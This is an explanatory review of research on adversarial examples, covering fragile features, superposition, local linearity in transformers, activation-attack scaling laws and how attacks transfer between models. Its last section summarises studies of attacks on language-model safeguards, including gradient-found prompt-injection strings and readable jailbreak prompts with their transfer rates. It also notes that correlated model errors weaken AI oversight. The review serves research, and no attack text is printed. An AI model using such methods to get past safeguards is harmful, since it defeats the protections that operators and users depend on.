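In one of several replies published in the journal *Distill* in 2019, Preetum Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples that did not transfer, and found that training on them did not produce a good classifier. At least some adversarial examples therefore do not depend on useful features. Ilyas and colleagues accepted this. They claimed only that fragile features are one cause of adversarial examples, and that networks will stay vulnerable as long as training lets them use such features.

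Gabriel Goh pointed out that the perturbations might also shift visible features slightly towards the new class, and showed that this leak could account for a small part of the accuracy in the random version. This objection applies less to the fixed version, because its visible features mostly point to the wrong answer. Goh also noted that the definition includes some odd cases, such as a robust useful feature combined with a fragile useless one. Ilyas and colleagues replied that networks trained on relabelled images would not have generalised if their features had been like this.

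Buckner's *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) accepted that the features predict labels but asked whether they are real properties of objects or artifacts of deep learning. A lens flare in a photograph is an artifact of the camera, but it can help predict where the sun is. The relabelling experiment can't answer this question because the networks that learned from the perturbations were deep image classifiers, like the one that produced them, and may share its artifacts.

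### Five features in two dimensions

The relabelling experiment concerns which patterns a network uses, not how it stores them. A layer can hold more features than it has dimensions if the features' directions overlap, which is called superposition. Some overlap is unavoidable in most language models. For example, Llama 3 8B computes logits for more than 128,000 tokens from a vector of 4,096 numbers, so the tokens' directions cannot all be perpendicular.

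Suppose a layer stores five features in two dimensions, with directions $w_1, \dots, w_5$ of length 1 that point to the corners of a regular pentagon. If the features have values $x_1, \dots, x_5$, the layer holds the vector $h = \sum_j x_j w_j$. A linear readout of the fifth feature gives

$$w_5 \cdot h = x_5 + \sum_{j \neq 5} x_j\,(w_5 \cdot w_j)$$

The sum on the right is interference from the other features. The two nearest directions are 72 degrees from $w_5$ and overlap with it by 0.309, while the other two are 144 degrees away and overlap by −0.809.

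An attacker can move this reading without touching the fifth feature. The most effective way is to change the other four in proportion to their overlaps, raising the two nearest by 0.25 and lowering the two furthest by 0.66. This change has a length of 1 and moves the reading by

$$\sqrt{2(0.309)^2 + 2(0.809)^2} = \sqrt{1.5} \approx 1.22$$

Changing the fifth feature itself by 1 moves the reading by only 1. A random change of length 1 to the other four features typically moves it by 0.61. When $n$ features are spread evenly over $m$ dimensions, the largest effect that a change of length 1 to the other features can have is $\sqrt{n/m - 1}$, so it depends on the number of features per dimension.

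Superposition works on normal data because most features are zero most of the time, so few of them interfere at once. A ReLU with a small negative bias can remove the small amount of interference that results. An attacker can defeat this by activating combinations of features that almost never occur together.

### Superposition and robustness in toy models

In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained small networks to compress a list of features $x$ into fewer dimensions and reconstruct it as $\text{ReLU}(W^\top W x + b)$. When the features were sparser (more often zero), the networks stored more of them in the same number of dimensions, and some networks with two dimensions arranged five features as a near-regular pentagon.

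Elhage and colleagues then attacked the networks with changes of up to a tenth of the average input length. Vulnerability rose more than threefold as superposition formed, closely tracking the number of features per dimension. More data might not help, because superposition is the best strategy for these networks even with unlimited sparse data. Adversarial training reduced superposition, but eliminating it required training against attacks as large as 80% of the input's length. The researchers were reluctant to say how far superposition causes adversarial examples in practice.

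Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, repeated the experiment with 100 features in 20 dimensions. With attacks like those of 2022, the correlation between vulnerability and features per dimension was about 0.99. With a gradient attack, vulnerability also rose overall, but it dipped when the network arranged its features in opposite pairs, so the number of features per dimension is not the only factor. To vary superposition, they had to make the features sparser, which also changed the inputs under attack. But they argued that this change should have made the networks look more robust.

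They also tested the reverse direction and found that adversarial training lowered the number of features per dimension. In one comparison, the ordinary network had about twice as much interference between features as the robust one. Some robust networks resisted attacks better than their remaining superposition would predict, which again suggests that the arrangement of the features matters.

### Indirect evidence from ResNet18

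Nobody can list all the features of a full-sized network, so Gorton and Lewis measured superposition in ResNet18 indirectly. They trained sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a layer's activations as a combination of a few features from a large learned set. With the same number of active features, the autoencoders reconstructed the activations of robust networks more accurately than those of ordinary networks. Gorton and Lewis took this as a sign that the robust networks had less superposition.

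They also counted active features in the last group of layers. A clean image activated 126 on average, an FGSM image 128 and a PGD image 351. The large rise under PGD fits the idea that strong attacks work through many interfering features. But an autoencoder trained on normal activations might use more features to describe any unusual vector.

Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) caution in their survey, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, that reconstruction error may differ between networks for reasons other than superposition, and that these have not been tested. For example, the activations of robust networks may vary in fewer directions, which would make them easier to reconstruct whether or not the networks' features overlapped. They also report that Bereska and colleagues (2025), using a different estimate, found that the number of features could rise as a network became more robust,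 when the task was simple and the network had spare capacity. The two estimates therefore conflict on how adversarial training affects features in real networks.

### Interference in linear networks

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, designed a task where the true class can be calculated after any attack. The input has $k$ groups of numbers, and the correct class is the group with the largest total. One linear layer, $W_e$, compresses the input into $m$ dimensions, and a second turns the result into logits using one direction $w_c$ for each class. The change that most favours class $b$ over class $a$ is

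$$\delta \propto W_e^\top (w_b - w_a)$$

In the trained networks, each group entered the layer along nearly the same direction that the network used to read its class. The best attack therefore changes group $c$ in proportion to $w_c \cdot (w_b - w_a)$, even if $c$ is unrelated to either class. PGD attacks closely matched this formula, with a cosine similarity of 0.97 for 6 classes in 2 dimensions and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30 dimensions.

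This match is weak evidence for superposition, because the formula is the gradient of the difference between two logits and PGD follows that gradient. The attacks should therefore match the formula even in a linear network with no overlapping features. Shi and colleagues likewise warn that the attack formula alone does not show that superposition causes the vulnerability.

The experiments that varied the amount of overlap are better evidence. They gave these accuracies under attack:

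| Size of the compressed layer | 1 class per dimension | 2 classes per dimension | 3 classes per dimension | 4 classes per dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 dimensions | 98.7% | 75.8% | 31.0% | 11.1% |
| 5 dimensions | 92.0% | 87.2% | 59.0% | 33.5% |

The larger number of classes can't explain the fall by itself, since accuracy was 87.2% with ten classes in five dimensions but 11.1% with eight classes in two. When every class had its own dimension, the directions became perpendicular, and none of 1,000 attempted attacks succeeded without changing the true class. All of these networks are linear from input to logits, so the difference between them came from overlap rather than linearity. However, Shi and colleagues note that the last test removed the compression along with the overlap. It therefore doesn't show how to remove overlap from a layer that must hold more features than it has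 dimensions.

Stevinson and colleagues also tested how often attacks transferred between networks that differed only in their random seeds. Attacks transferred 5% of the time when features were independent, 33% when the features of two classes tended to occur together, and 98% when the classes formed a circle in which neighbours often occurred together. Stronger correlations forced the networks to arrange their features in nearly the same way, apart from a rotation, which does not change the best attack.

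This result conflicts with a simple version of the linear explanation of transfer, in which networks trained on the same kind of data learn roughly the same linear function. The networks tested were all linear and all solved the task well, but attacks rarely transferred between them unless the data also determined how the features overlapped.

### Interference in image classifiers

Stevinson and colleagues then trained vision transformers to classify images, with a narrow layer just before the logits. For each successful attack, they measured how much the perturbation changed the logit of every class other than the original and the target. They compared these changes with how much each class's direction overlapped with the target's direction minus the original class's direction. When an attack made a model classify a truck as a car, for example, it also raised the logit for ship and lowered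 the one for horse.

| Width of the narrow layer, CIFAR-10 | Correlation between logit changes and overlaps | Accuracy without an attack | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.89 | 57.6% | 11.5% |
| 3 | 0.81 | 78.2% | 12.9% |
| 5 | 0.59 | 87.5% | 13.4% |
| 10 | 0.16 | 89.1% | 13.8% |

The correlations show that overlap between classes influences an attack's side effects. Some correlation is expected, because raising one logit in a two-dimensional layer must also move the logits of classes with similar directions. The last column is harder to explain by superposition. Average overlap fell from 0.61 to 0.12 as the layer widened, but accuracy under attack hardly changed. The attack made the narrowest network misclassify about 80% of the images it had classified correctly, and the widest about 85%.

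Stevinson and colleagues take the flat accuracy to suggest that the vulnerability is not simply due to a lack of capacity. It also suggests that overlap in the final layer was not the main cause, though features may still overlap in earlier layers. The evidence from these networks is correlational. Shi and colleagues conclude that nobody yet knows how common this cause is in deep networks generally.

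Weight decay can produce a similar effect without a narrow layer. When Stevinson and colleagues increased it from 0.1 to 2.0, the number of dimensions holding most of the variation fell from 29 to 6, and the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79. If interference does make networks vulnerable, more regularisation of this kind could make the problem worse, contrary to the older view that networks are regularised too little.

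### Agreement and disagreement with the linear view

Like the linear view, the fragile-feature and superposition accounts explain the contrast between crafted changes and noise through many small effects that add up. The relabelling results are also compatible with linearity. A perturbation made against a linear classifier follows the classifier's weights, so a second classifier trained on such perturbations could recover much of what the first learned.

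The explanations differ on what would make a network robust. Goodfellow and colleagues looked for more nonlinear models. The fragile-feature account predicts that changing the training data can be enough, which the rebuilt images partly confirmed. Superposition predicts that a network with more dimensions for the same features should be more robust, even if it is just as linear. This was true of the toy networks but not of the vision transformers. Gorton and Lewis also reinterpret the relabelling experiment, suggesting that the perturbations are useful for training because they contain interfering combinations of useful features. On that reading, a feature can be easy to attack because of how the network stores it, even if the pattern in the data is robust.

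The linear view still gives the most direct explanation for nonsensical inputs. Superposition might also contribute if noise activates many features at once and the biases no longer suppress the interference, but the toy experiments tested small changes to normal inputs, not noise. Fragile features may matter more for nonsensical images designed to get a confident answer. Buckner describes a 2019 study in which Zhou and Firestone showed people such images and asked them to guess the label a computer would choose. People did well above chance on most of the images, so they may be able to see some of the patterns that networks respond to.

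## Whether language models behave linearly near their inputs

If a language model is nearly linear around a prompt, its input gradient should accurately predict how a slight change to that prompt affects the output. The prediction should fail if the model is strongly nonlinear there, so checking it is a way to test the linear and nonlinear views on text. However, researchers have called transformers "linear" in three different senses, and only one of them concerns this prediction.

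### Three meanings of linearity

One claim is that models store concepts as directions. For example, a model might place the vectors for more positive film reviews further along a certain direction. Even if models store concepts this way, later layers may use them in a very nonlinear way. Suppose $s$ is how far a vector lies along the direction, and the output is $\tanh(20(s-1))$, a curve that jumps from about −1 to about 1 as $s$ passes 1. The gradient at $s = 0.8$ predicts that increasing $s$ by 0.4 will raise the output by 0.01, but the output actually rises by 2.00.

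To complete "Miles Davis plays the", a transformer has to turn its vector $v$ for Miles Davis into one from which it can read "trumpet". *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models* (2023) approximates this step by $Wv + b$, where the matrix $W$ contains the derivatives of the final vector with respect to $v$. The approximation is reasonable only if the model behaves almost linearly for every subject of that relation. Even then, it covers changes of subject, not changes to the rest of the prompt. Some features may not be directions. In *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2024) trained probes (small classifiers that read a model's activations) to predict safety failures, and found that nonlinear probes supported larger and more reliable interventions than linear ones.

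Another claim is that each layer's output is almost a linear function of its input. Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2024), in *Your Transformer is Secretly Linear*, collected the vectors before and after each layer of models from the GPT, Llama, OPT and BLOOM families. After centring and scaling the two sets, $X$ and $Y$, they searched for the matrix $A$ that best turns one into the other:

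$$\text{linearity} = 1 - \min_A \|XA - Y\|^2$$

Razzhigaev and colleagues report scores of about 0.99, where 1 is a perfect fit. Much of this fit comes from the residual stream, because each layer adds only a small update to a large running total. If the update is a tenth as long as the total and at right angles to it, leaving the vector unchanged already scores 0.99, however nonlinear the update is. When they looked at the updates alone, the score fell significantly. *How to Dissect a Muppet* (2022) reports a similar result for BERT, an older text model. The best linear map left 30–60% of the variance in the feed-forward layers' contributions unexplained.

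A good fit across many texts is also weak evidence about the slope near any one of them. The function $x + 0.01\sin(1000x)$ looks like a straight line on any ordinary graph, but its slope varies between −9 and 11. Razzhigaev and colleagues also point out that nearly linear layers can combine into a model that is not nearly linear.

The old explanations depend on a different claim, that a model's output changes almost linearly with its input near a given prompt. Directions for concepts and high linearity scores between layers are consistent with this claim but are not evidence for it.

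### Where transformers are nonlinear

*RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) lists the operations in a transformer that need special treatment because they are not linear. One is normalisation, which divides each vector by the spread of its own values, so doubling the vector leaves the result unchanged. The linear explanation of confident answers to noise relies on larger inputs producing larger logits, which normalisation largely prevents in a transformer.

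Attention is nonlinear because its weights depend on the text; if they were fixed, it would be linear. Suppose a head divides its weight between two positions. When their scores are equal, each gets 50%, and raising one score by 1 raises that position's weight to 73%. When one score is already higher by 6, that position has 99.8% of the weight, and raising its score by another 1 barely changes this. The head is therefore almost linear while one position has nearly all the weight, and clearly nonlinear when the weight shifts from one position to the other.

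The feed-forward layers apply an activation function that maps strongly negative numbers to almost zero, leaves large positive ones almost unchanged, and curves in between. Many recent models also use gates, which multiply two transformed versions of the same vector. The product of two linear functions is quadratic, so doubling the input can quadruple the output.

The additions in the residual stream also form a linear path from the input embeddings to the final normalisation step. The input gradient sums the effects of this path and all the paths through attention and feed-forward layers, so the trained weights determine how much the nonlinearities matter.

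Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, looked for the source of the nonlinearity by comparing the curvature of a neuron's own activation function with the curvature of the model's output as that neuron's value changes. Across three model families, the output's curvature was 2 to 66 times as large, and the two were almost uncorrelated. Most of the nonlinearity therefore came from how later layers responded to the change, so inspecting the model's parts one at a time would not reveal it.

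### The token-swap approximation

The linear prediction for text follows the same reasoning as FGSM does for images. Suppose an attacker replaces a token with embedding $e_{\text{old}}$ by one with embedding $e_{\text{new}}$. The predicted change in the loss is the difference between the embeddings times the input gradient at that position:

$$\Delta L \approx (e_{\text{new}} - e_{\text{old}}) \cdot \nabla_{e_{\text{old}}} L$$

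Suppose each embedding has two numbers, the gradient is $(0.5, -1)$, and the current token is at $(1, 0)$. Replacing that token with one at $(2, -1)$ changes the embedding by $(1, -1)$, so the predicted rise in loss is $0.5 + 1 = 1.5$. Replacing the original token with one at $(0, 1)$ should lower the loss by 1.5.

*Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) credits this method to the HotFlip work by Ebrahimi and colleagues, and uses it to find edits to a model's written reasoning that make the text less useful for training a copy. Testing every single-token swap in a 100-token text, with a vocabulary of 50,000, would take about five million runs of the model, but one gradient calculation gives a prediction for each swap. *Unlocking Token Rewards via Training-Free Reward Attribution* (2026) uses the same approximation to estimate how much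 each token in an answer contributes to its score from a reward model.

For a strictly linear model the prediction would be exact. For any smooth model, Zhang and Wang write the error for a change $\delta$ as

$$E = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top H \delta + \Phi(\delta)$$

where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives and $\Phi$ collects the higher-order terms. If the step becomes ten times longer, the linear prediction grows tenfold but the curvature term grows a hundredfold. Suppose the loss changes by $2t - 3t^2$ as the input moves a fraction $t$ of the way from one token's embedding to another's. A tenth of the way along, the gradient predicts a rise of 0.20 and the true rise is 0.17. At the new token, the gradient predicts a rise of 2, but the loss has actually fallen by 1.

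An attacker can change an image in small steps, but an attacker who replaces a token in a text can't move only a tenth of the way to the new token's embedding, because no token lies there. The same model can therefore be almost linear for tiny changes to its embeddings and far from linear for the smallest possible change to its text.

Training may make the problem worse. A language model normally trains only on the embeddings of real tokens, so training doesn't directly constrain its behaviour at points between them. This resembles the 2013 argument about the gaps around training images, but these gaps lie between all possible inputs, so someone who can only type text never reaches them.

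The gradient is still useful for choosing tokens, as Chan and colleagues showed with their crafted swaps, because it can identify harmful swaps even when its estimates of their effects are inaccurate.

### How well linear predictions match real changes

The most detailed measurements come from research into which parts of a model produce an answer. In activation patching, researchers run a model on two prompts that differ in a name or a single token. They copy one component's vector from one run into the other and record how the output changes. Attribution patching predicts that change from a gradient, using the token-swap formula with the component's two vectors in place of the embeddings. Comparing the predicted change with the measured one shows how linear the rest of the model is over a step caused by a real change to the text.

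Zhang and Wang made this comparison on three tasks, using models with 124 million to 9 billion parameters. For each prompt, they took the five components with the largest true effects and divided the average prediction error by the range of the true effects. In one task, the model had to work out which of two named people received an object, and they swapped the names. In the number-comparison and fact-recall tasks, they replaced one token with a random one.

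| Model | Names | Numbers | Facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 18.1% | 44.1% | not tested |
| Pythia-410M | 22.3% | 35.7% | 68.7% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 14.8% | not tested | 41.6% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 16.5% | 7.4% | 51.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 19.8% | 19.5% | 53.2% |
| Gemma-2-9B | not tested | not tested | 60.8% |

The errors depend much more on the task than on the size of the model. They are moderate for names and very large for facts, so even a single model can be closer to locally linear on one task than on another. Some of the difference may come from the edits, since swapping two names keeps the sentence sensible and inserting a random token usually doesn't.

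For Llama-3.1-8B on names, adding the curvature term cut the error from 19.8% to 8.4%, and splitting the change into five smaller steps cut it to 3.5%. The model's output therefore curves gently in this task, and a few gradients are enough to approximate it. For Pythia-410M on names, the curvature term raised the error to 47.5% because the step was too long for a quadratic estimate. Using five steps reduced the error to 18.0%.

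None of the corrections helped much on facts. Averaging the gradient over enough points between the two vectors would give the true change exactly, but the error for Pythia-410M was still 63.9% with ten points. Either the output changes abruptly between those points, or something other than curvature also contributed to the error.

Even inaccurate predictions ranked the components fairly well. The rank correlation with the true effects was between 0.35 and 0.72, where 1 means the same order. But some individual errors were large. The gradient underestimated the effect of one attention head in GPT-2 by a factor of 4.4 and ranked it 27th instead of 7th.

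Other comparisons show how much the result can vary:

- *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) reports that predictions explained only 27% of the variance in the true effects of connections between components. The true effects were about half as large as the predictions on average. For one connection that the researchers followed in detail, the effect grew quickly at first and then levelled off.
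- *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) compares two models that control robots from images and written instructions. The correlation between predicted and true effects was 0.946 in one, GR00T N1.7, and 0.089 in the other, π0.5.
- *Every Token Leaves a Ripple in the Stream of Thought* (2026) describes a case where the prediction works well. The researchers shrank single residual-stream vectors in Qwen2.5-1.5B while it processed eight chains of mathematical reasoning. The median change in the answer's log-probability stayed within about 10% of the linear prediction.

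Shrinking a vector keeps its direction, so it is probably a milder change than replacing one token's vector with another's. The median can also hide individual vectors for which the prediction failed.

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues found the most striking failure and a partial explanation for it. They swapped the names in 100 prompts of the kind Zhang and Wang used. For the feed-forward outputs of GPT-2 Large, the gradient's predictions had almost no correlation with the true effects (0.006). When they replaced the gradient with coefficients that treat the attention weights, the normalisation factor and the curved part of the activation function as constants, the correlation rose to 0.956.

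A linear formula could therefore predict the effects very well, but the gradient at the starting point gave the wrong slope. The nonlinear operations seem to have distorted that gradient without adding much to the overall change. This suggests that a model can look erratic at a small scale and nearly linear at the scale of a name swap, which is the opposite of what people usually mean by local linearity. However, the result covers only one task, and the improvement was smaller for attention outputs.

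All of these tests change internal vectors rather than the input. The effect of swapping a token passes through every layer, including those before the component under test, so predictions from the embeddings are probably no more accurate than predictions from the internal vectors.

### Plateaus and jumps between prompts

Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, followed the output along the whole path from one prompt to another. They took the residual-stream vectors at the last token of two prompts, $A$ and $B$, just after the first layer. They then moved gradually from $A$ to $B$ and measured how far the model's final vector $F$ had moved:

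$$d(\alpha) = \|F(A) - F(A + \alpha(B - A))\|$$

Here $\alpha$ runs from 0 to 1. If the output changes linearly, $d$ rises in a straight line.

In Qwen2-0.5B, the line was almost straight when the prompts had similar meanings, such as "She opened the dusty book and a cloud of mist" and the same sentence with "dust" in place of "mist". For prompts with different likely continuations, such as "The house at the end of the street was very" and the same text with "in" in place of "very", the output hardly changed at first, then jumped, then hardly changed again. Janiak and colleagues concluded that the space contains wide stable regions with sharp boundaries between them.

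This pattern matches neither of the old views. The output should start to change steadily as soon as the input moves on the linear view, while the nonlinear view of 2013 places small pockets of error right beside each input, and these regions are wide. Along a path that seemed to cross only one boundary, hundreds or thousands of gates in the last layer changed sign. Counts of such switches, like those Sotoudeh and Thakur made in image networks, can therefore greatly overstate how often the output noticeably changes direction.

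The plateaus also help explain why linear predictions fail in different ways. On a plateau, the gradient is near zero, so a linear prediction gives almost no change and misses the jump ahead. On a steep slope, extending the gradient overestimates the change when the output levels off, as in the 2023 example.

Training seems to create this structure. Models with random weights changed almost linearly between prompts. In tests on 1,000 pairs of unrelated passages, the jumps became sharper with more training and with larger models, from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. Razzhigaev and colleagues likewise found that the linearity score between layers fell during training on general text, though it rose when they fine-tuned models for specific tasks. Janiak and colleagues saw similar jumps in the GPT, Pythia, Phi and Llama families but not in Gemma. Yet on facts, Zhang and Wang's linear predictions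 were about as inaccurate for Gemma as for other models, so sharp boundaries can't be the only source of error.

A model can be flat along the path between two prompts and still change sharply in other directions. The $\sqrt{n}$ gap between worst-case and random changes applies here too, and it is a factor of about 60 for Qwen2-7B, whose vectors have 3,584 numbers each. Janiak and colleagues did not search for the worst direction, so an attacker who can change activations freely might leave a stable region after a much shorter step, though one who can only change tokens has far fewer directions to choose from.

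These measurements count against the claim that language models are generally too linear, at least for changes as large as a token. They also do not establish the 2013 view, because a model can be highly nonlinear between two prompts and still give sensible answers to both.

### Fort's test of the dimension argument

The linear explanation also relies on the input having many dimensions. *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations* (Fort, 2023) tested the related hypothesis that models are vulnerable when the attacker controls many more dimensions of the input than the output has. This hypothesis does not depend on linearity. An image classifier turns thousands of pixel values into one of perhaps ten classes. A language model can choose among 50,000 tokens at every step, so a longer target text adds output dimensions, while controlling more positions gives the attacker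 more input dimensions.

Fort let a gradient-based search add any vector to the activations at the first $a$ token positions, just after the embedding step. The goal was to make the model continue a random text with a particular sequence of random tokens. The longest sequence that the search could force in half of its attempts, $t_{\max}$, grew in proportion to the number of positions:

$$t_{\max} = \kappa a$$

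The constant $\kappa$ is the number of output tokens that one position's activations can determine. To predict it, Fort counted bits. If each activation vector has $d$ numbers of $p$ bits, one position gives the attacker $dp$ bits. Choosing one token from a vocabulary of $V$ takes $\log_2 V$ bits. If the attacker needs $\chi$ input bits to fix one output bit, then

$$\kappa = \frac{dp}{\chi \log_2 V}$$

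Take a width of 512, 16-bit numbers, a vocabulary of 50,000 and 20 input bits per output bit. One position supplies $512 \times 16 = 8{,}192$ bits, and each output token needs 15.6 bits, so

$$\kappa = \frac{8192}{20 \times 15.6} \approx 26$$

Control over a single position should therefore determine about 26 output tokens. For the smallest Pythia model, which has this width, Fort measured 24.2.

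| Model | Width $d$ | Output tokens per position $\kappa$ | Input bits per output bit $\chi$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 512 | 24.2 | 21.7 |
| Pythia-160M | 768 | 36.2 | 21.7 |
| Pythia-410M | 1,024 | 70.1 | 15.0 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2,048 | 128.4 | 16.3 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 2,560 | 104.9 | 25.0 |
| Phi-1 (1.3B) | 2,048 | 42.8 | 49.0 |
| Phi-1.5 (1.3B) | 2,048 | 78.4 | 26.8 |
| TinyStories-33M | 768 | 27.2 | 28.9 |

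In Fort's summary, it takes about 16 to 25 input bits to determine one output bit. This range fits the Pythia models well, but the other three models needed more input bits. Phi-1 and Pythia-1.4B have the same width and almost the same vocabulary, yet one position determined three times as many tokens in Pythia. Something besides width therefore also matters, perhaps the training data.

Fort's other tests support the idea that an attack's strength depends mainly on the number of dimensions it controls. In Pythia-1.4B, controlling only half of the numbers in each vector weakened the attack about as much as halving the number of positions, and so did requiring one perturbation to work on two texts at once. The distance between the attacked position and the target mattered much less. In Pythia-70M, putting up to 100 random tokens between them made no visible difference, and after 2,000 tokens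 one position still determined about 8 output tokens.

When Fort replaced tokens in Pythia-70M instead of changing activations, it took about 8 input tokens to determine one output token. A token carries 15.6 bits and an activation vector 8,192, so replacing a token should give about 525 times less control than changing an activation vector. It gave about 200 times less. That is a rough match for such a simple theory, and it suggests that the small number of possible tokens gives language models a good deal of protection that image classifiers lack.

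The bit counts depend on how many bits each activation is assumed to use. Storing the same activations as 32-bit numbers would double $\chi$ without changing the model's behaviour, and Fort thinks that trained models probably do not use all 16 bits. If Pythia-70M effectively used only 6, token swaps and activation changes would both require roughly 8 input bits per output bit. The proportional growth of $t_{\max}$ does not depend on the number of bits assumed.

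Fort's law supports the dimension argument but does not show that language models are linear. The straight line relates the number of positions to the number of tokens, not the size of a change to its effect on the logits. The search also recalculated the gradient many times, so it could succeed even if the function were strongly curved. And Fort set no limit on the size of the perturbations, whereas adversarial examples are puzzling because such small perturbations are enough. A test of the linear explanation would have to limit the size of the perturbations and check whether one gradient predicts the result.

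The experiments date from December 2023 and cover models with 33 million to 2.8 billion parameters, far smaller than today's leading systems. In the largest Pythia model, one position determined fewer tokens than in the narrower 1.4-billion-parameter model, contrary to the expected trend. The law's constants may therefore not hold for much larger models.

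## Whether language models fail on the same inputs, and whether averaging them helps

If attacks made for one language model often fool others, the models share weaknesses that averaging can't remove. Averaging can help more when attacks rarely transfer, but that would weaken the linear explanation of why attacks transfer, which predicts that models trained on similar data learn similar functions and so fail on the same inputs.

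*The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2025) gives the most hopeful case for averaging by proving that if equally good models fail independently, the chance that a majority fails falls exponentially with their number. An attack that fools each of seven independent models 30% of the time would fool a majority only 12.6% of the time. If the seven always fail together, the figure stays at 30%. Voting can also make failure more likely, since seven independent models that each fail 70% of the time give a wrong majority 87.4% of the time.

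### Text classifiers and question answering

The most systematic test of transfer in text predates today's language models. Yuan, Zheng and colleagues (2020), in *On the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks against Neural Text Classifier*, compared 63 classifiers of news stories and film reviews. These included convolutional networks, LSTMs (which read a text one token at a time) and the transformer BERT with two close relatives. The researchers replaced words with synonyms until a classifier made a mistake, then gave 500 of its successful examples to each of the others. On news stories, one attack method gave these transfer rates:

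| Attack made for | Fooled LSTMs | Fooled convolutional networks | Fooled BERT family |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTMs | 44.8% | 35.3% | 19.0% |
| Convolutional networks | 34.3% | 44.2% | 16.9% |
| BERT family | 35.7% | 34.8% | 39.6% |

All the classifiers learned the task from the same stories, yet fewer than half of the attacks transferred even between networks of the same type. Networks that share data and design therefore do not necessarily share most of their weaknesses. In the 2013 digit tests, by contrast, nearly all the enlarged changes transferred between two networks with the same training data. However, there is no equivalent way to enlarge a synonym swap.

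To find out which differences between classifiers matter most, Yuan and colleagues compared each rate with the rate between two copies of the target that differed only in their random starting weights. On news stories, the gap was 28.6 percentage points for a difference in tokenisation, 19.7 for architecture, 8.5 for word embeddings and 6.6 for depth. A second attack method produced the same order, but the gaps were only 1.3 to 3.0 points. The BERT models differed from the rest in several ways, including pretraining on far more text, so their resistance does not show what the transformer design contributes.

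Yuan and colleagues derived general word-replacement rules from their attacks, and some of the resulting texts did fool all 63 classifiers. In one, "President Bush" became "Chairman Bush". A classifier of any architecture could make this mistake if it had learned to associate chairmen with business news. Yuan and colleagues traced such rules to biases in the training data.

Random edits also cause errors, so a transfer rate means little without a control. *Exploring the Universal Vulnerability of Prompt-based Learning Paradigm* (2022) used the pretrained model RoBERTa to find three-word sequences that cause errors, then inserted them into texts for classifiers built on BERT. Across six tasks, the sequences succeeded 27–46% of the time, compared with 4–21% for a control of three random words. The paper attributes the sequences to unclean training text, which again suggests that the models'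 shared failures come from their data.

Newer results vary more. *Q-FAKER* (2025) reports attacks that work about equally well on different text classifiers. A model writes these attacks as new text, which preserves the original meaning less closely than swapping synonyms does. Some of the classifiers' "errors" may therefore be reasonable responses to a changed meaning.

In *Cats Confuse Reasoning LLM* (2025), Rajeev, Ramamurthy and colleagues added irrelevant text to maths problems, and this too sometimes changed the problems' meaning. They found additions that made DeepSeek V3 fail on 574 of the 1,618 problems it had solved. Of these, 114 (about 20%) also led to wrong answers from DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model of the same lineage. But when people checked the 114, only 60% still posed the original problem, and R1 had actually made a mistake on about 80% of those. That leaves about 55 of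 the 574 failures that truly transferred to R1, which is closer to 10%.

About half the attacks transferred to a smaller Qwen model trained on R1's answers. Such training, called distillation, may pass on the original model's weaknesses. But the smaller model also made nearly twice as many errors as R1 without any attack, so it may simply have been easier to fool.

### Shared mistakes on ordinary questions

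Models also share many mistakes on ordinary inputs. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined the answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 42.3% of the time, compared with 12.7% for random guesses. Sharing a developer raised this agreement by 6.6 percentage points, and sharing a base architecture raised it by 7.6. More accurate models agreed more often, even when they shared neither.

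Random guessing is a low bar, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. Accuracy also complicates comparisons between models, since two good models agree on most questions simply by being right. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, therefore adjusted for it. In its simplest form, their measure is

$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

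where $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the share of questions on which two models are both right or both wrong, and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is the share expected by chance. Two independent models with 90% accuracy would match on 82% of questions, so an observed 91% gives a score of 0.5. The full measure also distinguishes between different wrong answers and takes account of the models' probabilities. By this measure, mistakes became more alike as models became more capable.

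High correlation leaves little for averaging to cancel. If $k$ forecasts have errors of equal typical size, an average error of zero and a correlation of $\rho$ between each pair, averaging them multiplies the typical error by

$$\sqrt{\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{k}}$$

In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), GPT-4o, a Claude model and a Gemini model forecast the answers to 568 questions, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.77. With that correlation, averaging three models reduces the typical error by only 8%. With a correlation of 0.2, in the middle of the range the study cites for people, the reduction would be 32%. This comparison probably overstates people's advantage, because when an unlikely event happens, every sensible forecast is wrong in the same direction.

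None of this shows that attacks transfer between models. Every model may get a hard question wrong, but an attacker searches for the weak points of one particular model.

### Why reported transfer rates disagree

Studies of attacks on models' safeguards report transfer rates from about 2% to 96%. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) tested token strings that a gradient-based search had found for a small Qwen model. When the search had worked, the strings succeeded 61.3% of the time on that model, 24.7% on a larger Qwen model and 1.9% on Gemini 2.5 Flash. *Obscure but Effective* (2026) reports transfer rates of 76–96% between models from five developers for readable prompts in an unusual form of language.

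The kind of attack explains much of this difference. A token string found by gradient search relies on details of one model's tokeniser and embeddings, which its close relatives may share. A readable prompt works through its meaning, which capable models interpret in similar ways.

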